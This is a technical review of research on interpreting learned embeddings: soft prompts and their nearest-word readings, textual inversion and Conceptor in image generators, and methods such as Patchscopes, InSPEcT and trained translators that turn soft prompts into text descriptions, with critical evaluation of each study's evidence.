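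In line with this explanation, matching an irrelevant text reduced accuracy less in larger models. On two-class classification of film reviews, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights), between 0.5% and 0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion weights). Larger GPT-2 models have longer embeddings and more layers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of dimension and depth.

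Dimension should matter because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector can move a long way in directions nearly perpendicular to every word. Suppose a vector starts at a word's embedding of length 1, and training adds a perpendicular vector of length 3. The new vector has length √10, or 3.16, and its cosine similarity to the starting word is 1/3.16 = 0.32. If another word of length 1 has a similarity of 0.2 to the starting word and is also perpendicular to the addition, its similarity to the new vector is only 0.06. The starting word is still the nearest by a wide margin, although nine-tenths of the new vector's squared length comes from training.

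Khashabi and colleagues attribute "immense expressive power" to the early layers, but soft prompts have limits. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov et al., 2023) shows that a soft prompt can't change how much attention the model pays to one part of the input relative to another. It can draw out or combine skills the model already has, but it can't teach a task that requires a new pattern of attention. The two results are compatible, since the tasks in the waywardness experiment were well within GPT-2's abilities.

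### Where training leaves a prompt

The waywardness experiment shows that good prompts exist near irrelevant text, but not that ordinary training finds them. Khashabi and colleagues started the prompts at the chosen text and added a penalty for moving away from it. When they weakened the penalty, the prompts' overlap with that text fell, so training on the task alone tended to move at least some of the vectors to other words.

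Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues reported in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023) that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space away from natural language. They warned that comparing the two directly may be misleading. Good prompts have also been found right next to ordinary sentences, which is compatible with this result because a task can have good prompts in both places.

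*Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* (Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam, 2024) supports that view. Sedov and colleagues trained prompts of 20 vectors for a small Llama model from several kinds of random starting values. Some prompts ended up among the vocabulary embeddings and others far outside them, depending on the starting values and the learning rate. All reached about the same quality, although those that started far away took longer. Sedov and colleagues judged the positions mainly from two-dimensional plots, which can hide a lot in a space with so many dimensions, but the finding of similar quality does not depend on the plots.

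The clearest evidence about ordinary training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used no penalty to keep their prompts near any text. Their vectors started as a random sample of the vocabulary. In six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest one after training. In five of the models the vectors had moved far from that token, though, with a median similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34, much as in the calculation above. In the sixth, their direction had hardly changed (similarity 0.999). Reading these prompts by their nearest words would mostly return the random tokens they started from.

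A single learned token can behave the same way. Africa and Holmes started theirs from "thing", and "thing" was still its nearest word after training, even in two models where the token had moved far from its starting point.

Starting values can also make nearest-neighbour reading look better than it is. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), a learned token that makes a model answer in French has "French" as its nearest word. But the steering tokens started from the average embedding of the instruction's words, so this match would be expected even if training had added nothing readable. A token for combining two instructions started at zero instead, and training kept it perpendicular to the others. Its closest neighbours had a similarity of only 0.09 to 0.10, hardly better than random.

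### Testing the nearest words as a prompt

Researchers can test the nearest words by giving them to the model and seeing whether they work, rather than judging whether they look sensible. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a reading scrutable if people can understand it and faithful if it captures what the soft prompt does. The texts in the waywardness experiment were scrutable but not faithful.

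Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, tested whether the nearest words reproduce the effect of prompts trained normally, without a target text. They learned three vectors for BERT on each of four classification tasks, then replaced each vector with its nearest word. On the three tasks with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 71–78% to about 50%, which is chance. On news topics it fell from 86% to 50%, compared with 40% for a random prompt. The nearest words thus preserved little of the prompts' effect. But *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that nearest neighbours kept most of the effect in a model that processes images and text.

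Ju and colleagues proposed reading each vector as a weighted mixture of words instead. Their mixtures reached 67% to 75% on the four tasks. But BERT has 30,522 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so almost any vector, even a random one, can be written as a mixture of word embeddings in infinitely many ways. The existence of a mixture is therefore not evidence that it explains the prompt. To choose among the mixtures, Ju and colleagues favoured words that made BERT answer as the prompt did. This makes the chosen words more relevant, but it also adds task information to the interpretation.

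Ju and colleagues did use the mixtures to make a prediction. The words for a film-review prompt included "taste" and "quality", which suggested that the prompt made BERT respond to opinions about anything. To test this, they added "The food tastes delicious" to negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 78% to 52%, and from 87% to 3% for a prompt trained on the full dataset. The prediction was right, but they may not have needed the mixtures to make it. A sentence about great or terrible cats lowered the second prompt's accuracy nearly as much, although "cats" was not among the listed words.

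Another possibility is to require readable words from the start. Patel and colleagues did this by rewarding a prompt-search method for accuracy on film reviews and for text that is predictable to a language model. Adding the predictability reward lowered accuracy from 81% to 71% and changed the prompt from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The researchers see a fundamental trade-off between performance and interpretability. But the second prompt is no easier to understand than the first, so the experiment mainly shows that predictability is a poor measure of readability.

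Some researchers have tried other ways to put soft prompts into words. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites waywardness as a reason to train a separate model to translate soft prompts into text. Other researchers take descriptions from a model's activations.

### Effects that people can still read

Khashabi and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved". A prompt that solves a task is related to that task through its effect on the model. Their experiment shows only that the prompt's distance from the vocabulary need not reveal this relation.

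Zhang and colleagues found that the soft prompt had a readable effect on the model's output. They compared next-token probabilities in solutions to mathematics problems, with and without the prompt. It made "But", "Check" and question marks more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. With the prompt, the model tended to question an intermediate result before continuing, as the retrained model did. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' probabilities.

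A written instruction to question and check every intermediate result closed only 2.1% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that words can express. That conclusion is too strong for a single prompt and a handful of instructions, because another text might do better. They also describe clearly, in words, what the prompt does. They have shown only that a correct description of a prompt's effect may not produce that effect when the model receives it as an instruction.

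The model may also be able to partly describe what a soft prompt does. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), four vectors were trained to imitate the instruction "Be concise". Their nearest words included "London" and a Korean word for "became", with similarities of about 0.09. When the model, Gemma 3 4B, was asked what the instruction meant, one of its answers mentioned summarising "in a concise way", but the rest, such as "Rewrite", did not capture its meaning.

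## Textual inversion: learning a word for what images show

Soft prompts are hard to interpret partly because people have to infer what they do from many answers. In an image generator, a single picture can show much of what a learned embedding does. Gal and colleagues introduced textual inversion in August 2022 so that people could generate pictures of their own cat or a favourite toy, or in a particular artist's style, when captions could not describe these exactly. Other researchers later adapted the method to study what a generator associates with ordinary words.

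### From noise to a picture

Gal and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. An autoencoder compresses pictures into smaller arrays of numbers, and the model works on these arrays. A text encoder, a Transformer with its own embedding table, converts the caption into vectors. A noise predictor takes these vectors and a noisy array as input and estimates the noise in the array.

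To train the noise predictor, researchers take the array *z* of a real picture and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · *z* + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here α_t falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise as the step number t rises. With α_t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.5*z* + 0.87ε. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. Captions reduce this loss by indicating what the noise hides. If a faint shape could be a cat or a cushion, the word "cat" makes a cat more likely, which improves the prediction of the picture and therefore of the noise.

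### Learning the new word

Textual inversion keeps all of these networks frozen and trains one vector, *v*. The user supplies three to five pictures of the same object, preferably in different poses and settings. At each step, the program picks a picture, adds noise to it and pairs it with a random caption from a fixed list, such as "a photo of a S\*" or "a rendition of the S\*", where S\* is the new word. It then adjusts *v* to reduce the noise predictor's error. Written out, the task is to find

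*v*\* = the *v* that minimises E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y, *v*))‖²

where y is the caption, c(y, *v*) is the text encoder's output with *v* in the new word's place, ε_θ is the noise predictor, and E is the average over pictures, captions, noise and steps. In 2022, the 5,000 training steps took about two hours on two graphics processors.

By design, the captions do not describe the object, so any useful detail about it has to come from *v*. The object stays the same while the background changes between pictures, so details of the object reduce the loss most consistently. To learn a style, Gal and colleagues used captions like "a painting in the style of S\*".

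The loss also affects what the vector captures. An earlier method, PALAVRA, learned new words that distinguish one object from others. When Gal and colleagues used such words to generate pictures, the results included the beach or moon from the prompt but did not look like the object. Knowing that a particular mug is black and white with marks like writing may be enough to recognise it, but drawing it takes much more detail.

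The new words worked in sentences unlike the training captions. For example, the generator could put food in a learned bowl, although no caption had mentioned that bowls hold things. This resembles the sparrow experiment, in which a network attributed wings to a bird it had only learned to classify. The evidence is weaker here, because if the new word's embedding started as a copy of the one for "bowl", it may have kept that word's association with holding food.

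### Fidelity and editability

Gal and colleagues evaluated the new words with CLIP, a separate model that converts pictures and texts into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and a matching text have a high cosine similarity. To measure fidelity, they generated 64 pictures from "A photo of S\*" and compared them with the training pictures. To measure editability, they generated pictures from prompts such as "A photo of S\* on the moon" and "Elmo holding a S\*", and compared them with the text of the prompt without S\*. If the pictures show the right object but no moon, the vector scores high on fidelity and low on editability.

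Pictures generated from a single vector scored about as high on fidelity as real training pictures picked at random. The score comes from CLIP, which is more sensitive to what a picture shows than to precise shapes, so a high score does not mean the copies were exact. Using two or three vectors did not noticeably improve fidelity and made the object considerably harder to edit, even when the extra vectors were introduced one at a time during training.

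Across the variants, there was a trade-off between fidelity and editability. Vectors close to real words were easier to edit than those far away, but they captured less detail of the object. Lowering the learning rate or adding a penalty for distance from the starting word made the vector more editable. Using more pictures did not resolve the trade-off. In a test with 1 to 25 pictures of one sculpture, about five worked best. With more, the vector moved further from real words, and fidelity barely improved.

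Written descriptions did worse on both measures. Gal and colleagues showed people four pictures of each object and asked for a caption of at most 12 or at most 30 words that would let an artist recreate it. The captions missed details such as the colour pattern of a teapot, and the generator also followed the rest of the prompt less well. Gal and colleagues suggest that this is because generators tend to respond to only some of the words in a long prompt. People also ranked the generated pictures, and their 1,200 responses confirmed the overall pattern. The caption writers were not necessarily skilled at writing prompts, though, so better captions might have narrowed the gap.

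The method often reproduced an object's general character but not its precise shape. It could combine two learned words in one picture, but it could not reliably place the two objects side by side. Gal and colleagues suspect this is because every training picture centres on one object.

Gal and colleagues also tried to reduce bias in the generator's pictures of doctors. They trained a replacement for the word "doctor" on a small, more diverse set of pictures, and pictures generated with the new word showed people of more varied gender and ethnicity. The frozen generator could therefore already draw such doctors but rarely did so for the ordinary word. Their evidence is a set of sample pictures, and they give no measurements.

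### Why a close copy stops obeying the prompt

The denoising loss rewards every detail that *v* adds, and the training captions contain almost nothing else for *v* to interfere with. Training therefore doesn't penalize a vector that overrides the other words in a prompt. The problem appears only when a user adds something else to the prompt, such as a hat or a beach.

In *Mitigating Semantic Collapsing Problem in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (2025), Bui, Vu and colleagues tracked this process in a new word, V\*. They trained it on 16 pictures of an actor's face, starting from the vector for "man". At intervals during training, they replaced "man" with V\* in 200 varied sentences and compared the text encoder's outputs. The outputs moved away from those for the original sentences and became more similar to each other and to those for simple phrases such as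 "a photo of a V\*". The generated pictures looked more like the actor but matched the rest of the prompt less well. The vector for V\* became much longer than those of ordinary words, and its cosine similarity to "man" dropped sharply.

The length of the learned vector matters a great deal. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found that learned vectors often had a length above 20, compared with about 0.4 for real words. They identify two effects. First, the text encoder marks each word's place in the sentence by adding a position vector to its embedding, then rescales the sum to a standard length. If the embedding is very long, rescaling leaves almost nothing of the position vector.

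The second effect arises because each layer can add only a vector of limited size to the Transformer's running sum. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, it turns a vector of length 0.4 by 68 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 3 degrees. A very long vector therefore changes little as it passes through the layers and takes in little from the words around it.

The difference is smaller in actual text encoders, where ordinary learned words turned by an average of 21 degrees per layer, compared with 34 degrees for words that Kim and colleagues kept at a normal length. Both effects concern the new word's own vector, so they explain less directly why the generator omits a hat that has a separate word in the prompt. The measurements by Bui and colleagues help explain this omission, because they show the whole encoded sentence becoming more like the new word.

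Kim and colleagues also tested two remedies. One shortens the learned vector to a normal length after training. The other holds the length constant from the start and trains only the direction, with a slight pull towards an ordinary word for the object, such as "dog". The table shows automatic scores for two newer generators, SDXL and the smaller version of SANA 1.5.

| Method | Likeness (SDXL) | Match with prompt (SDXL) | Likeness (SANA) | Match with prompt (SANA) |
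|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.480 | 0.621 |
| Vector shortened after training | 0.243 | 0.466 | 0.253 | 0.655 |
| Length fixed during training | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.479 | 0.744 |

Shortening the finished vector destroyed much of the likeness, but it made pictures follow the prompt better, so length is at least part of the cause. Fixing the length throughout training worked better. This still lost some likeness on SDXL, but almost none on SANA. The trade-off Gal and colleagues found therefore comes partly from leaving the length unrestricted, and not only from a limit on what one vector can hold.

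Embedding length also affects nearest-neighbour reading. By cosine similarity, which ignores length, the neighbours of "apple" in CLIP's vocabulary include "apples", "fruit" and "peach". By straight-line distance, they include fragments such as "altrin" and "heartnews", whose embeddings merely have a similar length.

### Conceptor: building the new word from old ones

Textual inversion produces a vector that works but no description of it in words. In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024) addressed this by requiring the learned vector to be a sum of the vectors for existing words. Their method, Conceptor, also has a different aim, which is to find out what the generator associates with an ordinary concept. It therefore uses pictures that the generator itself has produced for that concept, rather than photographs of someone's toy.

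To study "president", for example, Chefer and colleagues generated 100 pictures from "a photo of a president" with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open generator. They then trained a small network *f* that takes the embedding *w*ᵢ of any vocabulary word and returns a coefficient of zero or more. These coefficients define two vectors:

*w*_N = Σ f(*w*ᵢ) *w*ᵢ, summed over all the words

*w*\* = the same sum over only the 50 words with the highest coefficients

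The loss is

L = L_rec + 0.001 · (1 − cos(*w*\*, *w*_N))

The first term is the denoising loss from textual inversion, with *w*_N as the new word's vector. The second term is small when the sum of 50 words points in nearly the same direction as the full sum, so dropping the other words changes little. Training changes only *f*. To save time, Chefer and colleagues first narrowed the vocabulary to the 5,000 tokens most similar to the pictures according to CLIP.

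As with Ju and colleagues' word mixtures for BERT, many different sums can give the same vector, since there are 5,000 words and only 1,024 dimensions. Conceptor reduces the ambiguity by using a network to calculate each coefficient from the word's embedding, so similar words are likely to get similar coefficients. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the training with new pictures and new starting values, about eight of the top ten words stayed the same for concrete concepts and seven for abstract ones. Learning the coefficients directly gave much less accurate pictures.

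For "painter", the top words included "Monet", "Picasso", "paint", "Impressionism", "artist", "studio" and "brushes". To find out which words mattered for a particular picture, Chefer and colleagues removed one word at a time from the sum and redrew the picture from the same starting noise. If the result was nearly identical according to CLIP, they left the word out permanently. In 67 of 100 pictures of painters, at least one famous artist's name remained at the end. Removing the names changed the painting in the picture or made it disappear.

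### Testing the words, and what they revealed

The failure of nearest-neighbour reading showed that a list of plausible words is not enough, so Chefer and colleagues gave the 50-word sum back to the generator for 188 concepts. They compared the resulting pictures with those generated from the original word, using the same starting noise for both. The average CLIP similarity was 86.2 out of 100, compared with 79.1 for PEZ, which searches for a text prompt that reproduces the pictures, and 78.7 for captions from an image-captioning model.

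They also compared the whole sets of pictures using FID, which measures the difference between two collections of images, so lower is better. Conceptor scored 9.8 and PEZ 18.2. Two sets of pictures generated from the original words differed by 7.1, so Conceptor came fairly close to the best achievable score. In a user study with 160 responses, 70% chose Conceptor's words as the best account of the pictures, 27% chose the captions and 3% chose PEZ's words.

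Some concepts consisted largely of famous examples. The words for "president" included "Obama", "Trump", "Biden" and "Nixon", and those for "rapper" included "Tupac" and "Drake". Removing "Trump" from the sum for one picture left a president who looked like Obama, which suggests that the face was a blend of the two men. Other associations were purely visual. One picture of a snake combined "twisted" and "gecko", and one of sweet peppers combined "pepper" and "fingers", since peppers and fingers have a similar shape. For "crane", reducing the weight of "stork" changed the shape of the machine, so both meanings of the word had contributed to the picture.

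Conceptor also revealed social biases. The words for "secretary" included "womens", "girl" and "ladies", those for "opera singer" included "obese", and those for "pastor" included "Nigerian". Lowering the coefficients of such words produced less stereotyped pictures. Chefer and colleagues stress that the method also finds biases that people can't see in the pictures, such as "jews" among the words for "journalist". These findings are the least certain, since nobody can confirm them by looking at the pictures. Such a word might reflect a real association or only correct for the combined effect of the other 49 words.

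Words act differently in a sum than they do by themselves. Alone, "link" makes the generator draw Link, a video game character, but in the sum for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture. Someone who reads the list without testing each word could easily misunderstand it.

### Does a sum of words reveal the concept or limit it?

A weighted sum of 50 word vectors can vary in at most 50 independent directions out of 1,024, so the restriction could exclude important parts of a concept. Chefer and colleagues estimated how much was lost by adding noise to new pictures of each concept and measuring the noise predictor's error with different inputs. The error was lowest with an unrestricted vector trained as in textual inversion, higher with Conceptor's sum, and highest with the concept's own word. The sum therefore misses some information but still describes the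 pictures better than the word used to generate them.

This result makes it harder to accept Chefer and colleagues' claim that the 50 words are the generator's "internal representation" of the concept. If the sum outperforms the word "president", the two can't be equivalent inside the generator. A safer claim is that the 50 words describe the pictures that "president" produces. The experiments that add or remove words all change the sum, so they don't show that the generator uses "Obama" and "Trump" when given only the word "president".

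The limits are clearer for objects that the generator has never seen. Chefer and colleagues applied Conceptor to photographs of a monster doll and got "Elmo", "Woolly", "Domo", "Crab", "Muppet" and "Shrimp". These words describe its fur, body and odd limbs, but they would fit many other dolls. The more unusual the object, the less the generated images looked like it. This was also true for the unrestricted vector, so the restriction to words was not the only cause.

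Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization*, propose a way to separate the part of a learned word that ordinary language covers from the part it does not. They encode many prompts twice, once with the learned word and once with the ordinary word for its class, such as "man", and subtract. The differences were fairly consistent across prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, so a learned word is roughly its class word plus a fixed vector that encodes the individual's identity. The approximation is loose, since some pairs of differences had a similarity of only 0.3. The result also applies to the text encoder's output rather than the input embedding, and the main tests used methods that retrain part of the generator.

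### Learned words in image generators since 2025

Training a separate word for each object is no longer the usual way to personalise an image generator. Kim and colleagues needed about seven minutes per object on SDXL, but *SwiftPie* (2026) calls even a few minutes impractical. According to *Decomposing Subject-Driven Image Generation via Intermediate Structural Prediction* (2026), the field has moved towards pretrained encoders that need no training for each new object. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) keeps the learned word but trains a network to predict its embedding from a single picture. Predicting the embedding is faster than training it for each object but, as with CoLLEGe, gives weaker evidence about what the frozen model contains.

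Other methods don't limit the new word to a single input embedding. *Inline Critic Steers Image Editing* (2026) lists several that use different vectors for different layers or stages of denoising. *TokenVerse* (2025) keeps the input embeddings unchanged and learns an offset for each word of a caption. The offset changes how the generator's layers scale and shift that word's activations. From one picture with the caption "a person dancing at dawn", it can learn the person, the pose and the light separately, and users can then combine them with concepts from other pictures. This largely overcomes the difficulty Gal and colleagues had with multiple concepts. However, the result is no longer a single point in the embedding space that researchers can compare with ordinary words.

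Work on interpretation has focused on splitting pictures into parts. *CusConcept* (2024) learns weights over vocabulary words, much as Conceptor does, but separately for attributes the user chooses. Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability*, learn one word for an object and others for attributes such as its colour and material, all from one picture. They add a constraint that the representation of two words together should be a weighted sum of their separate representations. They argue that earlier methods separated concepts without ensuring that they could be recombined.

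*Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, 2026) also searches for hidden biases, but without access to the generator's weights. Its example is a generator that always draws a president with a red tie, although the prompt describes only a president writing a speech. The method starts with random sequences of tokens, blends the embeddings of the better ones, and replaces each blended vector with its nearest token. It then adds the tokens to the prompt and uses CLIP to score how well the resulting text matches the pictures. Because the score is computed on the readable tokens rather than the blended vectors, the method avoids the main weakness of reading a soft prompt by its nearest words.

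With a large search budget, the method matched the pictures better than the six methods Zheng and Fang compared it with. However, they made the test pictures by giving Midjourney, a commercial image generator, prompts that stated the "hidden" concept. So the experiment shows that the method can find words for something visible in a set of pictures, but the method has not yet uncovered an association that a generator learned in training.

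## Turning soft prompts into readable descriptions

The words nearest to a soft prompt can be misleading, so researchers have tried other ways to turn it into text. They have copied its activations into a request for a description, rewarded readability while training the prompt, and trained a second model to translate soft prompts into text.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used a language model's ability to write text to describe its own activations. Their method runs the model twice. The first run processes a source prompt, and the program saves the activation *h* at one position in layer ℓ. The second run processes a target prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x". When this run reaches layer ℓ\*, the program overwrites the placeholder's activation:

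x at layer ℓ\* ← *h* from layer ℓ

The model then finishes the computation and writes a continuation. If *h* comes from the last word of "United States" and the continuation is "New York City", that one vector was enough for the model to find the answer.

In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and asked for a description. Activations from the first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. Those from layers 4 and 5 produced a description of a royal title, and those from layer 6 produced one of Diana herself. The model had apparently combined more of the name with each layer.

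Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after ℓ\* can add information. If a vector only identifies Microsoft, the description may still name the company's chief executive because later layers supply the name. The method therefore shows what the model can work out from a vector, which may be more than the vector contains.

### Applying the method to soft prompts

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced InSPEcT, which adapts Patchscopes to soft prompts. Its target prompt lists a few classification tasks with their possible answers, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", and ends with one x for each vector in the soft prompt. InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt alone, saves the activations of all its vectors at one layer, and uses them to replace the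 activations at the x's. If the model processes the soft prompt as a task description, it should continue the list with a description of that task.

Ramati and colleagues used the same five tasks as the waywardness experiment, with two Llama models of 7 and 8 billion weights. The version they published in 2025 adds a third Llama model with 70 billion. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies throughout training. They left the question-type task out of the results because its soft prompts worked poorly and gave poor descriptions.

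Each description received two scores. The class rate is the share of the task's possible answers that the description mentions. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the most similar of eight to ten reference descriptions, ignoring very common words. Four graduate students also rated 218 descriptions, and their ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at 0.66.

The best descriptions mentioned every answer and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9. One of these, for film reviews, was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The share of answers mentioned and the ROUGE-1 score generally rose with the soft prompt's accuracy on its task, and longer prompts gave better descriptions than shorter ones.

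The tasks listed in the target prompt might have suggested the content of the descriptions. To check this, Ramati and colleagues tried an empty target prompt and the meaningless "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". The descriptions became messier but still included correct answers. One for the news task began "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and went on to politics, fashion, gaming and other topics. A weakness of the class rate is that it ignores incorrect topics, so it would give this description a perfect score for including all four correct ones.

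Another problem is that training rewards a soft prompt for making the answer words likely. Its activations might make those words likely in any text, even if the model doesn't treat the activations as a description of a task. Some examples suggest that the activations encode more than the answer words. With an empty target prompt, one film-review prompt led the model to write about a reviewer who liked a movie, although neither answer word, "positive" or "negative", refers to movies.

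### The search for the right layers

InSPEcT needs no training, but someone has to choose the layers ℓ and ℓ\*. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill used it as a baseline in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* and found that most choices produced nonsense. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, they searched all 1,024 pairs of layers, which took about 25 minutes per task on a powerful graphics processor.

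Picking the winner by comparing the descriptions with the known task is a bigger problem than the computing time, because someone who wants to identify an unknown soft prompt can't make that comparison. They could use a pair of layers that worked for other soft prompts, but the best pair was (27, 0) for one collection of tasks and (22, 1) for another.

### Finding a shortcut from a description

Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for faults in soft prompts. They trained ten prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one of the three answers, so a model can guess the answer from a single word. This time they asked in the target prompt which features were used to classify each label.

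Words with such a bias became more frequent in the descriptions as soon as training began, while two comparison groups of words became slightly less frequent. The researchers then tested whether the model's predictions were biased too. For example, if 65% of the sentence pairs containing "outside" are implications and the model predicts 70%, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the biased word appeared in the description and centred on zero when it did not (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹).

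This is the strongest evidence for InSPEcT, because the descriptions pointed to a fault the researchers could measure independently. The p-value probably overstates the strength of that evidence, since the many comparisons come from only ten prompts. The comparison words also came from the descriptions. Words that are common in SNLI but unrelated to the answer would have been a better control, because a soft prompt might elicit any word frequent in its training data.

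Descriptions can also omit information that the soft prompt carries. For film reviews with five grades, the descriptions often mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". The soft prompts behind these descriptions did carry some information about the "terrible" grade, since with them the model labelled 43.1% of the terrible reviews "terrible" (and 50.1% "bad"). Ramati and colleagues, however, suggest that these prompts may not have picked up the extreme grades.

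### Rewarding readability during training

Patel and colleagues tried to avoid the need for a description by making the prompt itself readable. To measure whether a reading is faithful, they propose the distance from each vector to its nearest token, or the change in the model's outputs or task performance when the nearest tokens replace the vectors. To measure whether people can understand it, they use its perplexity according to GPT-2 XL, a language model, which is low for predictable text. The full objective is

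J(*P*) = task loss(*P*) + λ · perplexity(nearest tokens of *P*)

where λ sets the importance of readability. Ordinary gradient descent can't minimise the second term, because the nearest token changes in jumps. Patel and colleagues therefore turned to PEZ, the text-search method that Chefer and colleagues later compared with Conceptor. PEZ keeps a continuous vector, calculates the gradient at the nearest token and applies it to the vector.

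PEZ failed before the perplexity term could be added. A small T5 model answered 38% of yes-or-no questions correctly with PEZ, the same as with no prompt, and 62% with a soft prompt. The two figures add up to 100%, which would happen if the model always gave one answer with PEZ and always gave the other with the soft prompt. So even the soft prompt may have learned very little.

The main experiment instead used RLPrompt, which trains a network to write text prompts that get a high reward. With prompts of 15 tokens, rather than the five in the earlier example, adding the predictability reward lowered accuracy from 78% to 69%, and the prompt mostly repeated "Site", "Manager" and "State". When predictability was the only reward, accuracy was 50%, which is chance. Repetition easily lowers perplexity because a language model assigns a high probability to further repeats of a word.

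In a second task, rewriting reviews in a different style, the perplexity reward lowered the score for preserving content by only about 10%. Real words such as "description" replaced fragments such as "Ggrated", but the prompts still weren't sentences. RLPrompt works with text from the start, so these experiments didn't involve turning a soft prompt into readable text. They show that making text prompts more predictable lowered scores for one small model on two tasks.

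### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to take a soft prompt as input and describe it. Training requires many soft prompts with known descriptions. Since nobody knows everything a soft prompt encodes, they used a description of the task the prompt was trained on as an approximation.

The experiments used two collections of tasks. For the first, a language model invented 5,500 classification tasks, each with five related labels (such as drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar) and 100 sentences per label. The translator had to produce the list of labels. The second collection took 539 training tasks and 96 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set of language tasks with written instructions. Here the translator had to produce the instruction, and ten paraphrases of each instruction enlarged the training set.

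For every task, Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one translator per collection, starting each from a copy of the same model because they assumed it could already partly interpret its own soft prompts. The table compares the translators with InSPEcT on tasks that were not used to train them. The first three rows show results for the label translator, and the last two for the instruction translator.

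| Test | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels named, new five-label tasks | 80% | 0% |
| Labels named, film reviews with five grades | 100% | 60% |
| Labels named, types of question | 83% | 16% |
| Word overlap with the true instruction (ROUGE-L) | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| Score when used as a prompt, relative to the soft prompt | 32% | 13% |

The first row is good evidence that the translator reads information from the vectors, because it could hardly name four out of five labels by guessing what a typical task looks like. For the musical instruments, it named all five and added harp, cello and banjo. InSPEcT's 0% is less informative, because Kongsomjit and colleagues chose a single pair of layers on 50 tasks and used it for the whole collection.

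The translator accurately described some soft prompts that worked badly. One prompt for distinguishing pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was right only 41% of the time, but the translator named all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues see this as contrary to Ramati and colleagues' finding that better prompts give better descriptions. But the two results are compatible, because Ramati and colleagues compared prompts for the same task, whereas accuracy across different tasks also depends on how hard the labels are to tell apart.

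The last row of the table shows how well the descriptions work as prompts. For each new task, the translator wrote ten descriptions, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples. On the test examples, these descriptions scored an average of 0.22 for word overlap with the correct outputs, compared with about 0.7 for the soft prompts. The claim that the text keeps 32% of the soft prompt's performance comes from this comparison. Without selection, the score was 0.18, or about a quarter of the soft prompts' score. Selection also requires examples of the task, which someone with only the soft prompt would not have.

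### What the methods can invent

| | InSPEcT | Rewarding readability | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None, but a search over layers | For every prompt | Once for each base model |
| Possible inventions | Plausible continuations of the target prompt | None, because the text is the prompt | Tasks like those in its training data |
| Checks | Comparison with the known task; measured bias | Accuracy and perplexity | Comparison with the known task; use as a prompt |

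The translator's mistakes are often fluent. For the film reviews with five grades, the translator for instructions described sorting messages into invitations, calls for retweeting and other information. For a task about subjective and objective sentences, it named both labels correctly but wrongly added that the texts were Amazon food reviews. A reader who didn't know the real task would have no reason to doubt either description. InSPEcT's failures tend to be easier to recognise because many are gibberish.

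Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured this kind of invention for descriptions of ordinary activations. They trained a describing model on facts about imaginary people, then gave it activations from a model that had never seen those facts, so a faithful description could not include them. With Patchscopes, the describing model still stated them in 24% to 50% of cases. InSPEcT is less likely to invent things this way because the model that the soft prompt was trained for also describes it, whereas the translator has learned hundreds or thousands of tasks that the original model did not learn in that form.

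One safeguard is to run the same procedure without the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* did this with soft prompts for finding objects in images. The model described the objects with the soft prompt active, then summarised its descriptions as a text prompt. These text prompts scored 12.5 on average, compared with 12.2 for the same procedure without any soft prompt, so the soft prompt added little to the score.

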